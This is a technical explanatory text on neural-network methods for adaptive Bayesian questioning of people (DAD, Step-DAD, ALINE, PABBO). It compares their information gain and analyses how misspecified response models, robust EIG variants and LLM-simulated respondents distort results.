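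As with a single answer, the score cannot exceed log₂(L + 1), which is 2 bits here, and the gap between the bound and the true total EIG shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The ceiling limits the training score but not the information the network can gather. In one test, Foster and colleagues had the network choose where to take 30 sensor readings to locate two hidden signal sources. They trained it with 2,000 contrastive samples, which cap the score at 7.6 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). When they measured the finished network with 500,000 samples, it gathered at least 10.9 nats.

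Step 4 is harder for comparisons than for sensor readings, because a choice between two options doesn't change smoothly as the question changes. With a few questions, the program can sum over every sequence of answers, but 20 two-way questions allow about a million sequences. Foster and colleagues therefore use a standard gradient estimate that needs only the sampled interviews. It adjusts the questions to make the answers in high-scoring interviews more probable.

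### A network that ignores the order of the answers

The order of the answers does not affect the posterior, so it should not affect the next question either. Foster and colleagues prove this for the best policy and build it into the network. An encoder E turns each question and its answer into a short list of numbers, 16 in their experiments. The system adds these lists together, and a second network F turns the total into the next question:

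next question = F( E(q₁, y₁) + … + E(q_t, y_t) ).

Because addition ignores order, interviews with the same question-answer pairs always lead to the same next question. An ordinary network would have to learn this from examples, and 20 answers have over 10¹⁸ possible orders. The sum also has the same number of entries after two answers as after twenty, so one network can choose questions throughout the interview.

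### Money now or money later

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on a question that psychologists use to measure impatience: "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" The network chooses R and D for each of 20 questions. The response model gives the delayed £100 a present value of 100/(1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience. With the median k under the prior, £100 in 30 days is worth £70 today, and £100 in a year is worth £16. The chance that the person waits for the £100 is

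0.01 + 0.98 × Φ( [100/(1 + kD) − R] / α ),

so θ consists of k and a noise level α. The comparison included an adaptive rule from psychology and Badapted, a stepwise Bayesian method designed for this kind of question. Badapted updates its belief with a particle method after each answer and then searches for the question with the highest EIG. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the information gathered from simulated people.

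| How the system chooses its 20 questions | Total EIG (nats) | Computing time per interview |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list written by a researcher | 1.86 | None |
| Fixed list optimized for EIG | 2.52 | None |
| Adaptive rule from psychology | 3.50–3.51 | 0.09 seconds |
| Stepwise Bayesian design (Badapted) | 4.45–4.54 | 25 seconds |
| DAD network | 5.02–5.12 | 0.09 seconds |

The network gathered about twice as much information as the best fixed list and at least 10% more than the stepwise method. Foster and colleagues suggest two reasons why it can beat the stepwise method despite doing no calculation during the interview. The stepwise method relies on an approximate posterior, and a poor approximation leads to poor questions. It is also greedy, whereas the network is trained to do well over the whole interview.

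They confirmed the second reason in a case small enough to solve exactly, locating one source on a line with two readings. The greedy policy takes its first reading at the centre of the prior. The network takes its first reading to one side, at about −0.4, and its second on the other side, which gives a higher total EIG.

The network's speed matters less for the money questions than the table suggests, because Badapted takes little more than a second per question and most people would tolerate that. In the test with two hidden sources, however, a stepwise method took about two and a half hours to choose 30 readings, while the network took 0.05 seconds.

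The network's money questions soon cluster around the amount that makes the simulated person indifferent between the two offers. As with the gambles in the prenatal testing example, people tend to answer least reliably near indifference. If they make more mistakes there than the response model assumes, the network's advantage will be smaller than the table shows.

### Lifting DAD's restrictions

DAD needs a formula for the probability of each answer, answers that are independent given θ, and queries that can vary continuously. The last two conditions often fail when the queries go to people, because someone's answer may depend on the previous question and a shop can only ask about the items in its catalogue.

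*Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* removes the need for a formula for P(h | θ) by training a second network, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic takes a complete interview and a θ and returns a score for how well they match. This score replaces log P(h | θ) in the contrastive bound, which remains a lower bound, as it does for a single answer. The method also allows answers to depend on earlier ones, if the policy reads the history in order instead of adding it up.

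With two hidden sources and ten readings, this method gathered at least 7.75 nats, compared with 7.97 for DAD, which could use the exact probabilities. Part of its success came from an attention mechanism that lets the network weigh each reading in light of the others. With simple sums in both networks instead, it gathered 7.14 nats. Training differentiates through the simulated answers, so both queries and answers must be continuous. The method therefore suits ratings on a sliding scale but not choices between two options.

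*Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022) trains the policy from rewards alone, without calculating how the score would change if a question were slightly different. The policy can therefore choose from a discrete list of queries, and the response model doesn't need usable gradients, provided that it gives the probability of each answer.

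The simplest reward is the contrastive score at the end of the interview, but it doesn't show the policy which questions were useful. Blau and colleagues instead reward each question with the amount by which its answer raises the score. In the hotel interview with two "b" answers, the reward is 1.58 bits for the first question and 0.36 for the second. If the second answer is "a", the second reward is −1.58 bits. The rewards always add up to the final score, so maximizing their sum also maximizes the bound.

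They compared the methods on the problem with two sources and 30 readings:

| Method | Total EIG, lower and upper bounds (nats) |
|---|---|
| Stepwise Bayesian design | 7.77–7.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only at the end | 9.79–9.90 |
| DAD | 10.97–12.38 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for each question | 11.73–12.36 |

Rewarding each question clearly helped. Blau and colleagues conclude that their method also beats DAD by a considerable margin, but the two ranges overlap, so the final totals don't establish this. The difference was clearer in the first few readings, when DAD gathered less information than the stepwise method. DAD overtook the stepwise method later, whereas the reinforcement-learning policy was ahead throughout. An early lead matters in interviews because people can leave at any time.

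Some simulators provide neither probabilities nor gradients. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy for these simulators by combining reinforcement learning with bounds that need only simulated answers. The policy was competitive with other methods on three benchmarks.

### Further training during the interview

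A network with fixed weights must handle every possible interview, even though each person produces only one. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) let the general network ask the first questions, then pause to train it further for the person being interviewed. The system computes a posterior from the answers so far, simulates more interviews with people drawn from this posterior instead of the prior, and trains the network to ask the remaining questions well.

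The split is valid because total EIG is a sum over the questions. After the first answers, the best way to choose the remaining questions depends only on the current belief and how many questions are left.

Hedman and colleagues tested the method on the money questions, with a pause after the tenth. They also tested it on a task in which a simulated shopper compares two baskets of three goods and marks a preference on a sliding scale, with a pause after the fifth of ten comparisons.

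| Method | Money questions (nats) | Baskets of goods (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 2.52 | 9.3–11.2 |
| Stepwise Bayesian design | 4.45–4.54 | 13.3 |
| DAD | 4.78–4.81 | 10.2–11.5 |
| Step-DAD | 6.71–6.72 | 13.9–14.6 |

On the money questions, pausing to retrain the network raised the total information gain by 40% and took 1% as many training steps as the original network needed. On the baskets, DAD did worse than stepwise design. Answers pile up at the two ends of the sliding scale, and Hedman and colleagues think this traps training in mediocre policies. Step-DAD did better than stepwise design, but the difference is within the margin of error. Asking a fixed list of five comparisons, updating beliefs once, and then asking a second fixed list of five also reached at least 13.0 nats, so most of the gain on this task came from using the first answers once.

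Pausing to train the network further helps most just after the middle of the interview, when the system has learned something about the person and still has questions to ask. In the test with one hidden source, about a minute of computing clearly improved the results. Hedman and colleagues also found that a network with 10,000 initial training steps, plus 2,500 during the session, did as well as DAD with 50,000. But each new person needs another 2,500 steps, so the total reaches 50,000 after 16 people.

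### Learning to ask and to infer together

DAD chooses questions without computing a belief about the user's preferences, but a hotel assistant still needs one at the end to decide which room to book. Two later methods train networks both to choose the questions and to produce that belief.

*ALINE* (2025) uses one transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two outputs. One output chooses a query from a list of candidates, and the other gives an approximate posterior over θ. The true θ is known during training, so each question's reward is how much its answer raises the log probability that the posterior assigns to that θ. This is the learned-posterior bound applied to a whole interview, and it has no log(L + 1) ceiling. The designer can also target the questions at only some of the unknowns. But *ALINE* gives a separate distribution for each parameter, so it cannot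 express, for example, that guests who like pools also tend to like gyms. A new prior requires retraining.

*JADAI* (2025) trains three networks together: a policy, a network that summarizes the history, and a posterior network. The policy's reward for each question is the drop in the posterior network's error. Simulated interviews vary randomly in length, so the networks also train on short ones. The program sometimes replaces the policy's query with a random one.

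### Adding what is already known

Interviews with 500 patients give a clinic some information about the next one, but DAD and the later methods cannot use such information without further training. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends *ALINE* to accept it as an extra input. The user can supply a histogram for each parameter or the complete interviews of earlier respondents. A filter compares each item with the current person's answers and removes items that seem not to fit them.

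They tested the idea on ten comparisons of baskets, with interviews with five earlier respondents as extra input. "Similar" respondents had almost the same preferences as the current one, and "unrelated" respondents had preferences drawn independently. The older networks have no input for earlier interviews, so the researchers added those answers to the current person's history.

| Policy | No extra input (nats) | Five similar respondents (nats) | Five unrelated respondents (nats) |
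|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 11.5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| ALINE | 13.4 | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13.5 | 13.9 | 13.1 |

Adding the answers of similar people more than halved the information that DAD gathered, because the network was trained only on ten-question interviews and could not handle one that seemed to contain fifty extra answers. The new method gathered slightly more information when given answers from similar respondents and slightly less when given answers from unrelated ones. The reinforcement-learning policy with no extra input gathered more than the new method did with five similar respondents, so a better policy helped more here than the extra answers did.

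Most of the protection against bad information came from training on a mixture of similar and unrelated respondents. The filter alone raised the total only from 13.0 to 13.1 nats with unrelated respondents. The filter is also least reliable in the first few rounds, when it has few answers to compare with the extra information and good prior knowledge would help most. In a test with two hidden sources, an accurate histogram for each coordinate let the network reach *ALINE*'s final total several readings earlier, but its lead shrank towards the end.

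### Training for the decision

All these networks learn to maximize information, so, like greedy EIG selection, they can ask about pools and gyms even when the answers cannot change the booking. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) instead trains a transformer to improve the decision made after the questions. One output chooses the next query, and another predicts the outcomes on which the decision depends. These predictions can be used to estimate the expected value of each possible decision without computing a posterior.

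*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to finding a person's favourite option through comparisons. It trains a transformer on random reward functions, most of them drawn from a Gaussian process with a smooth hill added so that each function is likely to have a clear peak. The network's only inputs are the comparisons so far, the number of questions asked and the total number allowed. It scores every pair from a set of candidate options, typically 256 (about 32,600 pairs), and draws the next question according to the scores.

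The reward after each question is the true value of the best option shown so far, which is available because the training program generated the function. A low discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, leads to faster progress at first but a worse final result. Rewards alone are a weak signal at the start of training, so the network is first trained to predict the outcomes of comparisons.

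Zhang and colleagues compared the network with five Gaussian process methods, including qEUBO and two versions of expected improvement. They measured regret, the gap in value between the best possible option and the best one shown so far. Each result is the average of 30 runs with simulated answers.

| Problem | How the network's regret compared |
|---|---|
| Functions like those in training | About equal to the best Gaussian-process method |
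| Three standard test functions, not in training | Lowest |
| Settings for machine-learning models | Lowest on average, with one version of expected improvement close behind |
| 85 kinds of candy | Second |
| 100 kinds of sushi | Third |

On the five problems in the first two rows, the network was on average 12 times as fast as the quickest Gaussian-process method. The candy and sushi results varied widely between runs, so the exact rankings mean little. The network was still competitive there with methods that fit a new model to every user, even though its training included no food data.

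The network has an advantage because it learns from the true values of options, which the other methods never see. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the values with rankings, the network still did well on a simple one-dimensional problem. The regret measure is also lenient, because showing a good option improves the score even if the system could not yet tell that the option was the best. A good score therefore may not be enough for a shop that has to choose one option to recommend at the end.

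Each network works only for options with a fixed number of features. Options with more features also need more candidates to cover the range, so choosing each question takes longer.

### Training cost, interview length and unfamiliar people

For the money questions, Foster and colleagues trained DAD for 100,000 steps with 500 simulated people in each, or 50 million simulated interviews in total, to learn about two parameters. That much training is reasonable for a survey with many thousands of participants. A project with a few dozen participants would do better with stepwise design if its response model is simple enough for quick updates. The designer also has to retrain the network, at least in part, after changing the prior, the response model or the features of the options.

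Networks vary in how well they work in interviews longer than those they were trained on. DAD's network, trained for 30 sensor readings, still beat the other methods when Foster and colleagues changed the number of readings. But the results were worse when Hedman and colleagues took networks trained for 20 money questions and had them ask 40. From question 17 onwards, a network with no further training gathered at most about 1 nat of information, while one trained further after questions 8 and 16 gathered at least 4.2. These figures come from only 16 simulated people.

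The most serious risk is that a person differs from those in the simulations. A stepwise method searches again after every answer, so it can react to surprising answers. A network with fixed weights has to extrapolate to histories it rarely or never saw in training, and its next question may be useless even if the response model describes the person correctly.

Hedman and colleagues measured the loss in the test with one hidden source, where DAD gathers about 7 nats of information if the source's position comes from the training prior. As they drew positions from distributions increasingly different from that prior, DAD's total fell to essentially zero, while the network that was trained further during the session still gathered some information in every case. They didn't run this test on preference questions.

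Further training can help only if the posterior estimate is accurate. The system estimates the posterior by drawing 20,000 values of θ from the prior and weighting them by the person's answers, and its results were worse with 4,000 draws. If the person's θ is far in the tail of the prior, few or none of the draws will be near it, so the network will again be trained on simulated people unlike this one.

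## When the model of the person is wrong

A model is misspecified when no value of θ makes it match how the person answers. More computation can improve a crude posterior or a network applied to people unlike those it was trained on, but it cannot fix a wrong model. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that an experimenter who designs by expected information gain relies on the model twice, to choose which data to collect and to interpret them.

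Ordinary fitting uses the model of the person only to interpret answers, while Bayesian experimental design also uses it to choose the questions. If the questions are a random sample of the choices that matter, even a wrong model tends towards its best approximation of those choices. A wrong model that picks its own questions tends towards its best approximation for those questions, which may cover only a small and unrepresentative part of the catalogue.

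### A guest who errs 30% of the time

The hotel assistant assumes that a guest names the wrong hotel 10% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 30% and the assistant asks "a or b?" once or twice.

| Answers | Chance the assistant predicts | True chance | Assistant's probability of T3 (nightlife) | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
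| a, a | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| one of each | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| b, b | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

After one "b", the assistant switches to the nightlife hotel, but the quiet hotel is still the better booking, worth 6.3 points to 3.7. Each "b" should multiply the odds of nightlife by 7/3, but the assistant multiplies them by 9, so after two its odds are about 15 times too high.

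Asking once leaves this assistant worse off than not asking. It expected the question to raise the value of the booking from 8 points to 9, but it follows an answer that is right only 70% of the time, so the average falls to 7. It also predicted an information gain of 0.358 bits, but the log probability it assigns to the guest's true type drops by 0.095 bits on average. The actual average gain can be negative even though EIG cannot, because EIG is the gain the model predicts. An assistant that knew the true error rate would have gained 0.077 bits on average.

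A second question helps somewhat, because switching after "b, b" is correct even at the true error rate. Bookings are then worth 8.3 points on average, while the assistant expected 9.5. The assistant books the right hotel 83% of the time but gives its bookings an average probability of 91% of being right. If the guest's mistakes are persistent, the second "b" adds no information, so the correct probability stays at 0.37 while the assistant's estimate rises to 0.95.

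### How wrong assumptions steer the questions

Assuming too little noise also changes which questions look best. In the discussion of BALD, a comparison of two unrelated options scored 0.41 bits and a comparison of two nearly identical ones scored 0.08. If the person's random errors are really three times as large as the model assumes, the true values are 0.09 and 0.01. The first score is then about five times too high and the second eight times too high, so comparisons of nearly identical options look better than they should relative to other questions.

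The logit model can also overrate extreme pairs, because it scores them highly for their large differences even if the options are so unlike that the person starts to guess. Noise can vary widely within one interview. In the game-controller study, Zhang and colleagues assigned a noise scale of 9 to choices made with the lowest confidence and 0.01 to those made with the highest, but the system had to use one fixed value to choose every question.

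If the prior rules out a person's true type, the assistant may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the hotel assistant's model leaves out nightlife guests and gives T1 and T2 a probability of 0.5 each. Both types would answer "a or b?" in the same way, so the question has an EIG of zero and the assistant keeps asking about pools and gyms instead. A nightlife guest answers those questions at random, and random answers seldom split evenly. After ten of them, there is a 75% chance that the assistant gives one of these types a probability of at least 98.8%, although the guest is neither.

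Missing features can send the questions back to the same place again and again. Suppose a guest rates hotels by size, from 0 for the smallest to 10 for the largest, and likes medium ones best. The value of size x is x(10 − x), which is 25 in the middle and 0 at both ends, but the assistant assumes a straight line. With numerical ratings and constant noise, EIG is highest where the predicted value has the largest variance:

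Var(intercept) + 2x Cov(intercept, slope) + x² Var(slope).

This expression curves upward as a function of x, so it is always largest at one end of the range. The assistant therefore asks only about the smallest and largest hotels, hears ratings near 0 for both, and concludes that the guest values every hotel at about 0. Its mean squared error is 333, compared with 56 for a line fitted to hotels of random sizes. The guest's ratings cannot change which hotels it asks about, because in this model the variance after each rating does not depend on the rating itself.

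Zhang and colleagues assume that tastes stay fixed over the 40 comparisons, and they list fatigue, habituation, careless answers and the surrounding situation among the things their model leaves out. After a hotel guest has answered "a" twice, repeating the question has an EIG of only 0.008 bits, so the assistant asks about other things and would miss a change of mind. If it did ask again, Bayes' rule would count old answers as heavily as new ones. After ten "a" answers, it would take ten "b" answers to bring the belief back to the prior. Answers may also depend on earlier questions. For instance, a guest who has just seen a luxury suite may judge a plain room more harshly.

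### Informative questions against random ones

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested whether questions chosen by EIG can do worse than random ones. In their simplest simulations, the data followed a quadratic curve. A learner that assumed a quadratic or cubic curve improved faster with EIG questions than with random ones, and both kinds of questions led to the same accuracy. A learner that assumed a straight line ended up with worse predictions from EIG questions than from random ones. The loss grew as the best available line got further from the true curve. Each comparison covered 100 questions and 1,000 simulated experiments.

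Sloman and colleagues then simulated people answering 200 questions, each a choice between nothing and a money gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its actual probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner reached the best predictions sooner with EIG questions. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better, EIG questions led to systematically worse predictions than random questions did. The parameters were set so that no version of expected utility theory could match the answers, so the comparison does not show how often the problem arises with milder errors.

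Evidence from real people is thinner. In one case, the mini-golf robot that assumed a weighted sum lost the benefit of choosing its questions by EIG. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern with simulated users. The error of a linear reward model never fell below 10%, however many questions the system asked, while a Gaussian process kept improving. The paper also suggests that EIG can favour regions where the model has little data, because the candidate reward functions extrapolate differently there.

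A flexible reward model is the most direct remedy where the data allow it, though its parameters are harder to interpret. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that statisticians have long studied how sensitive Bayesian answers are to their assumptions, but have done much less work on the sensitivity of Bayesian designs.

### Learning how noisy the person is

A system can treat the noise level as unknown too. Suppose the hotel assistant considers error rates of 10% and 30% equally likely. It then gives nightlife a probability of 0.50 after one "b" and 0.76 after two. Both values fall between those in the two columns of the table above. Contradictory answers now also provide evidence about the error rate, because they occur 18% of the time at the lower rate and 42% at the higher one. A single contradiction raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.7.

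Measuring noise uses up some of the questions, and repeated questions are tedious for the person. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) studies unknowns of this kind, which affect the answers but are not the target of learning. It concludes that they can mislead the system unless learning about them is also an aim. The noise levels the system considers must also include something close to the truth. A model with a constant error rate cannot represent a person who errs mainly on near-ties, whatever rate it learns.

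Assuming too much noise from the start is cruder but often works. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation of the noise tenfold in their curve-fitting task, the disadvantage of EIG questions disappeared. The improvement was almost the same when they kept the questions chosen under the old noise level and changed only the fitting, so nearly all of it came from interpreting the answers more cautiously. Assuming extra noise also reduced the bias in the gambling task. But the system learns less from each answer, so it needs more questions if its original model was right.

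### Planning for the worst nearby model

Robust EIG scores a query by the information it would give if the model were wrong in the most damaging way within set limits. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) developed the idea for errors in the prior. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) also allows errors in the response model. It takes the worst case over all joint distributions of θ and the answers within a fixed KL divergence of the assumed one.

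The solution depends on one number α, between 0 and 1, which measures trust in the model. The system updates its belief by

new belief ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ, q)^α,

and when α is close to 1, the score of a query is approximately

robust EIG(q) ≈ EIG(q) − ½(1 − α) × variance of log [ P(θ | y, q) / P(θ) ],

measured in nats. The subtracted term penalizes questions whose benefit varies widely from one answer to another. At α = 1 both formulas reduce to the ordinary ones, and as α approaches 0 every question scores zero.

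With α = 0.5, each "b" from the hotel guest multiplies the odds of nightlife by 3 instead of 9. The assistant's probabilities after one and two such answers are 0.43 and 0.69, much closer to the correct 0.37 and 0.58 for a guest who errs 30% of the time. But if the guest errs only 10% of the time, the assistant waits for a second "b" before changing a booking it should have changed after the first.

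Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on a simulated comparison of two product versions, where responses varied more than the model assumed. Over 10,000 experiments, the average error of the estimates was 0.106 with the standard method, 0.071 with the best α, and 0.120 with the lowest α they tried. When they split the subjects between the versions at random, the gentler update alone reduced the error from 0.109 to 0.090, so about half the improvement did not depend on choosing a better design. They could identify the best α only because the simulation provided the true answer, whereas a designer has to pick α before collecting any data.

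Barlas and colleagues replace the response probabilities with a loss function, both when choosing a design and when updating. Their main version protects against outliers by giving less weight to an observation the further it lies from what the model expects. It uses the slope of the log probability with respect to the answer, so it suits ratings on a scale but not choices between two options. Giving surprising answers less weight is also a problem for preferences because those answers may be the ones that matter, as when a hotel guest gives the surprising answer "b", which is true for many guests.

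### Mixing in random questions

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, derive a bound that explains why asking some questions at random helps. The bound multiplies the error caused by a wrong model by a factor. This factor is a kind of question's share of the choices the system must predict, divided by its share of the questions the system asks, for the kind where that ratio is largest. If one question in five is drawn at random from the choices the system must predict, the factor cannot exceed 5. The theorem covers a learner that fits independently drawn data, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for an adaptive interview, though it can still serve as a guide.

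A few random questions may not improve the fit much. In the hotel-size example, making one question in five random lowers the mean squared error only from 333 to 233, because the two extremes still dominate the fitted line. Making half of them random lowers it to 125. Random questions are probably more useful as a check. The assistant's line predicts a rating of about 3 for a medium-sized hotel, so a rating of 25 would show that something is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a score for how well an experiment can detect a wrong model, which a designer could use to choose such checks deliberately.

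Tang, Sloman and Kaski also built a score that multiplies EIG by two other factors. One is higher for questions that make the whole set resemble the choices to be predicted, and the other is higher for questions where the error from limited data should offset the model's bias. In simulations of curve fitting, locating signal sources and tracking a drug in the blood, the combined score predicted better than EIG alone and better than random selection. On the last two tasks its questions resembled the target choices least, so resemblance is not the only thing that matters. None of the tasks involved human choices, and the method needs a known set of target choices and hand-tuned settings.

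### Replacing the KL divergence

EIG averages the logarithm of a ratio, so it is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the person gives that answer one time in a hundred, the probability is off by only about 0.01, but the log of the ratio is about 13 bits. *Beyond Expected Information Gain* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with an integral probability metric. This metric is the largest gap between a function's average under the prior and its average under the posterior, over a chosen class of functions of θ.

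If the functions in the class are bounded, an error in the response model provably changes a query's score by at most a constant times the average error in the response probabilities. A similar theorem limits the effect of a wrong prior. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, uses unbounded functions, so the guarantee needs extra conditions, such as a prior that gives little probability to extreme values of θ.

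The Wasserstein distance also lets the designer specify which mistakes are serious. For the hotel guest, the distance between two types can be the points lost by booking one type's hotel for the other, which is 0 between the two quiet types and 10 between a quiet type and the nightlife type. The question "a or b?" then scores 2.56 and "c or d?" scores zero, so the assistant asks "a or b?", which can change the booking but was not the question with the highest EIG. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% halves the score for "a or b?" but reduces its EIG by almost four-fifths.

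A steadier score does not correct the belief, because this assistant updates with the same wrong response model. After a "b", it would still give nightlife a probability of 0.69.

Wu and colleagues tried several such metrics on a preference model with one unknown. A simulated user responded on a sliding scale, and the system chose among 81 possible items. Only 2 items came within 80% of the best KL score, compared with 11 for the Wasserstein distance. A rough search finds a broad peak more easily than a narrow one. When the system could consider only every eighth item, it lost on average 23% of the achievable range of the KL score and 5% of the range of the Wasserstein score. With every second item, KL lost less than two of the other metrics did. The Wasserstein score took 0.3 seconds per item and the KL score took 14, but the KL program had to estimate probability densities from samples,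 which two-way comparisons do not require. These experiments varied the search but kept the model of the user correct, so they do not test the protection that the theorems describe.

### Simulated people who are too helpful

Many experiments in this field simulate answers with the same response model the system uses, so they cannot reveal misspecification. Researchers increasingly ask a language model to play the person instead, but its answers also differ from a real person's. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *From Questions to Decisions* with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. An AI agent has to produce a plan, such as a delivery schedule, while someone else holds facts missing from the records, such as a vehicle that must return by 10:00. In 79 sessions, 19 participants played the person holding those facts and wrote 321 replies.

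After a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact that would correct it 43% of the time. A language model with ordinary instructions left it out 7% of the time. This changed the results for the same planning agent on the same 22 tasks:

| Who held the facts | First plans that could not be carried out | Final plans that could not be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Language model, ordinary instructions | 48.5% | 6.1% |

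The simulated person made the first plan look harder than it was and recovery look slightly easier. The researchers then built a calibrated simulator that accepts, rejects, hints or corrects at rates taken from the participants' sessions. This simulator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Calibrating it requires real sessions first, and about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented, compared with none of the original's.

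The hidden facts in Ask2Decide are constraints, not tastes, so the 43% figure does not carry over to preference queries. The same kind of error could still mislead any system that learns from what people leave unsaid. Suppose a plan would break a certain constraint if it existed, and the person's reply does not mention that constraint. If people left out such constraints only 7% of the time, the silence would be 14-to-1 evidence that the constraint does not exist. At 43%, the evidence is a little over 2 to 1.
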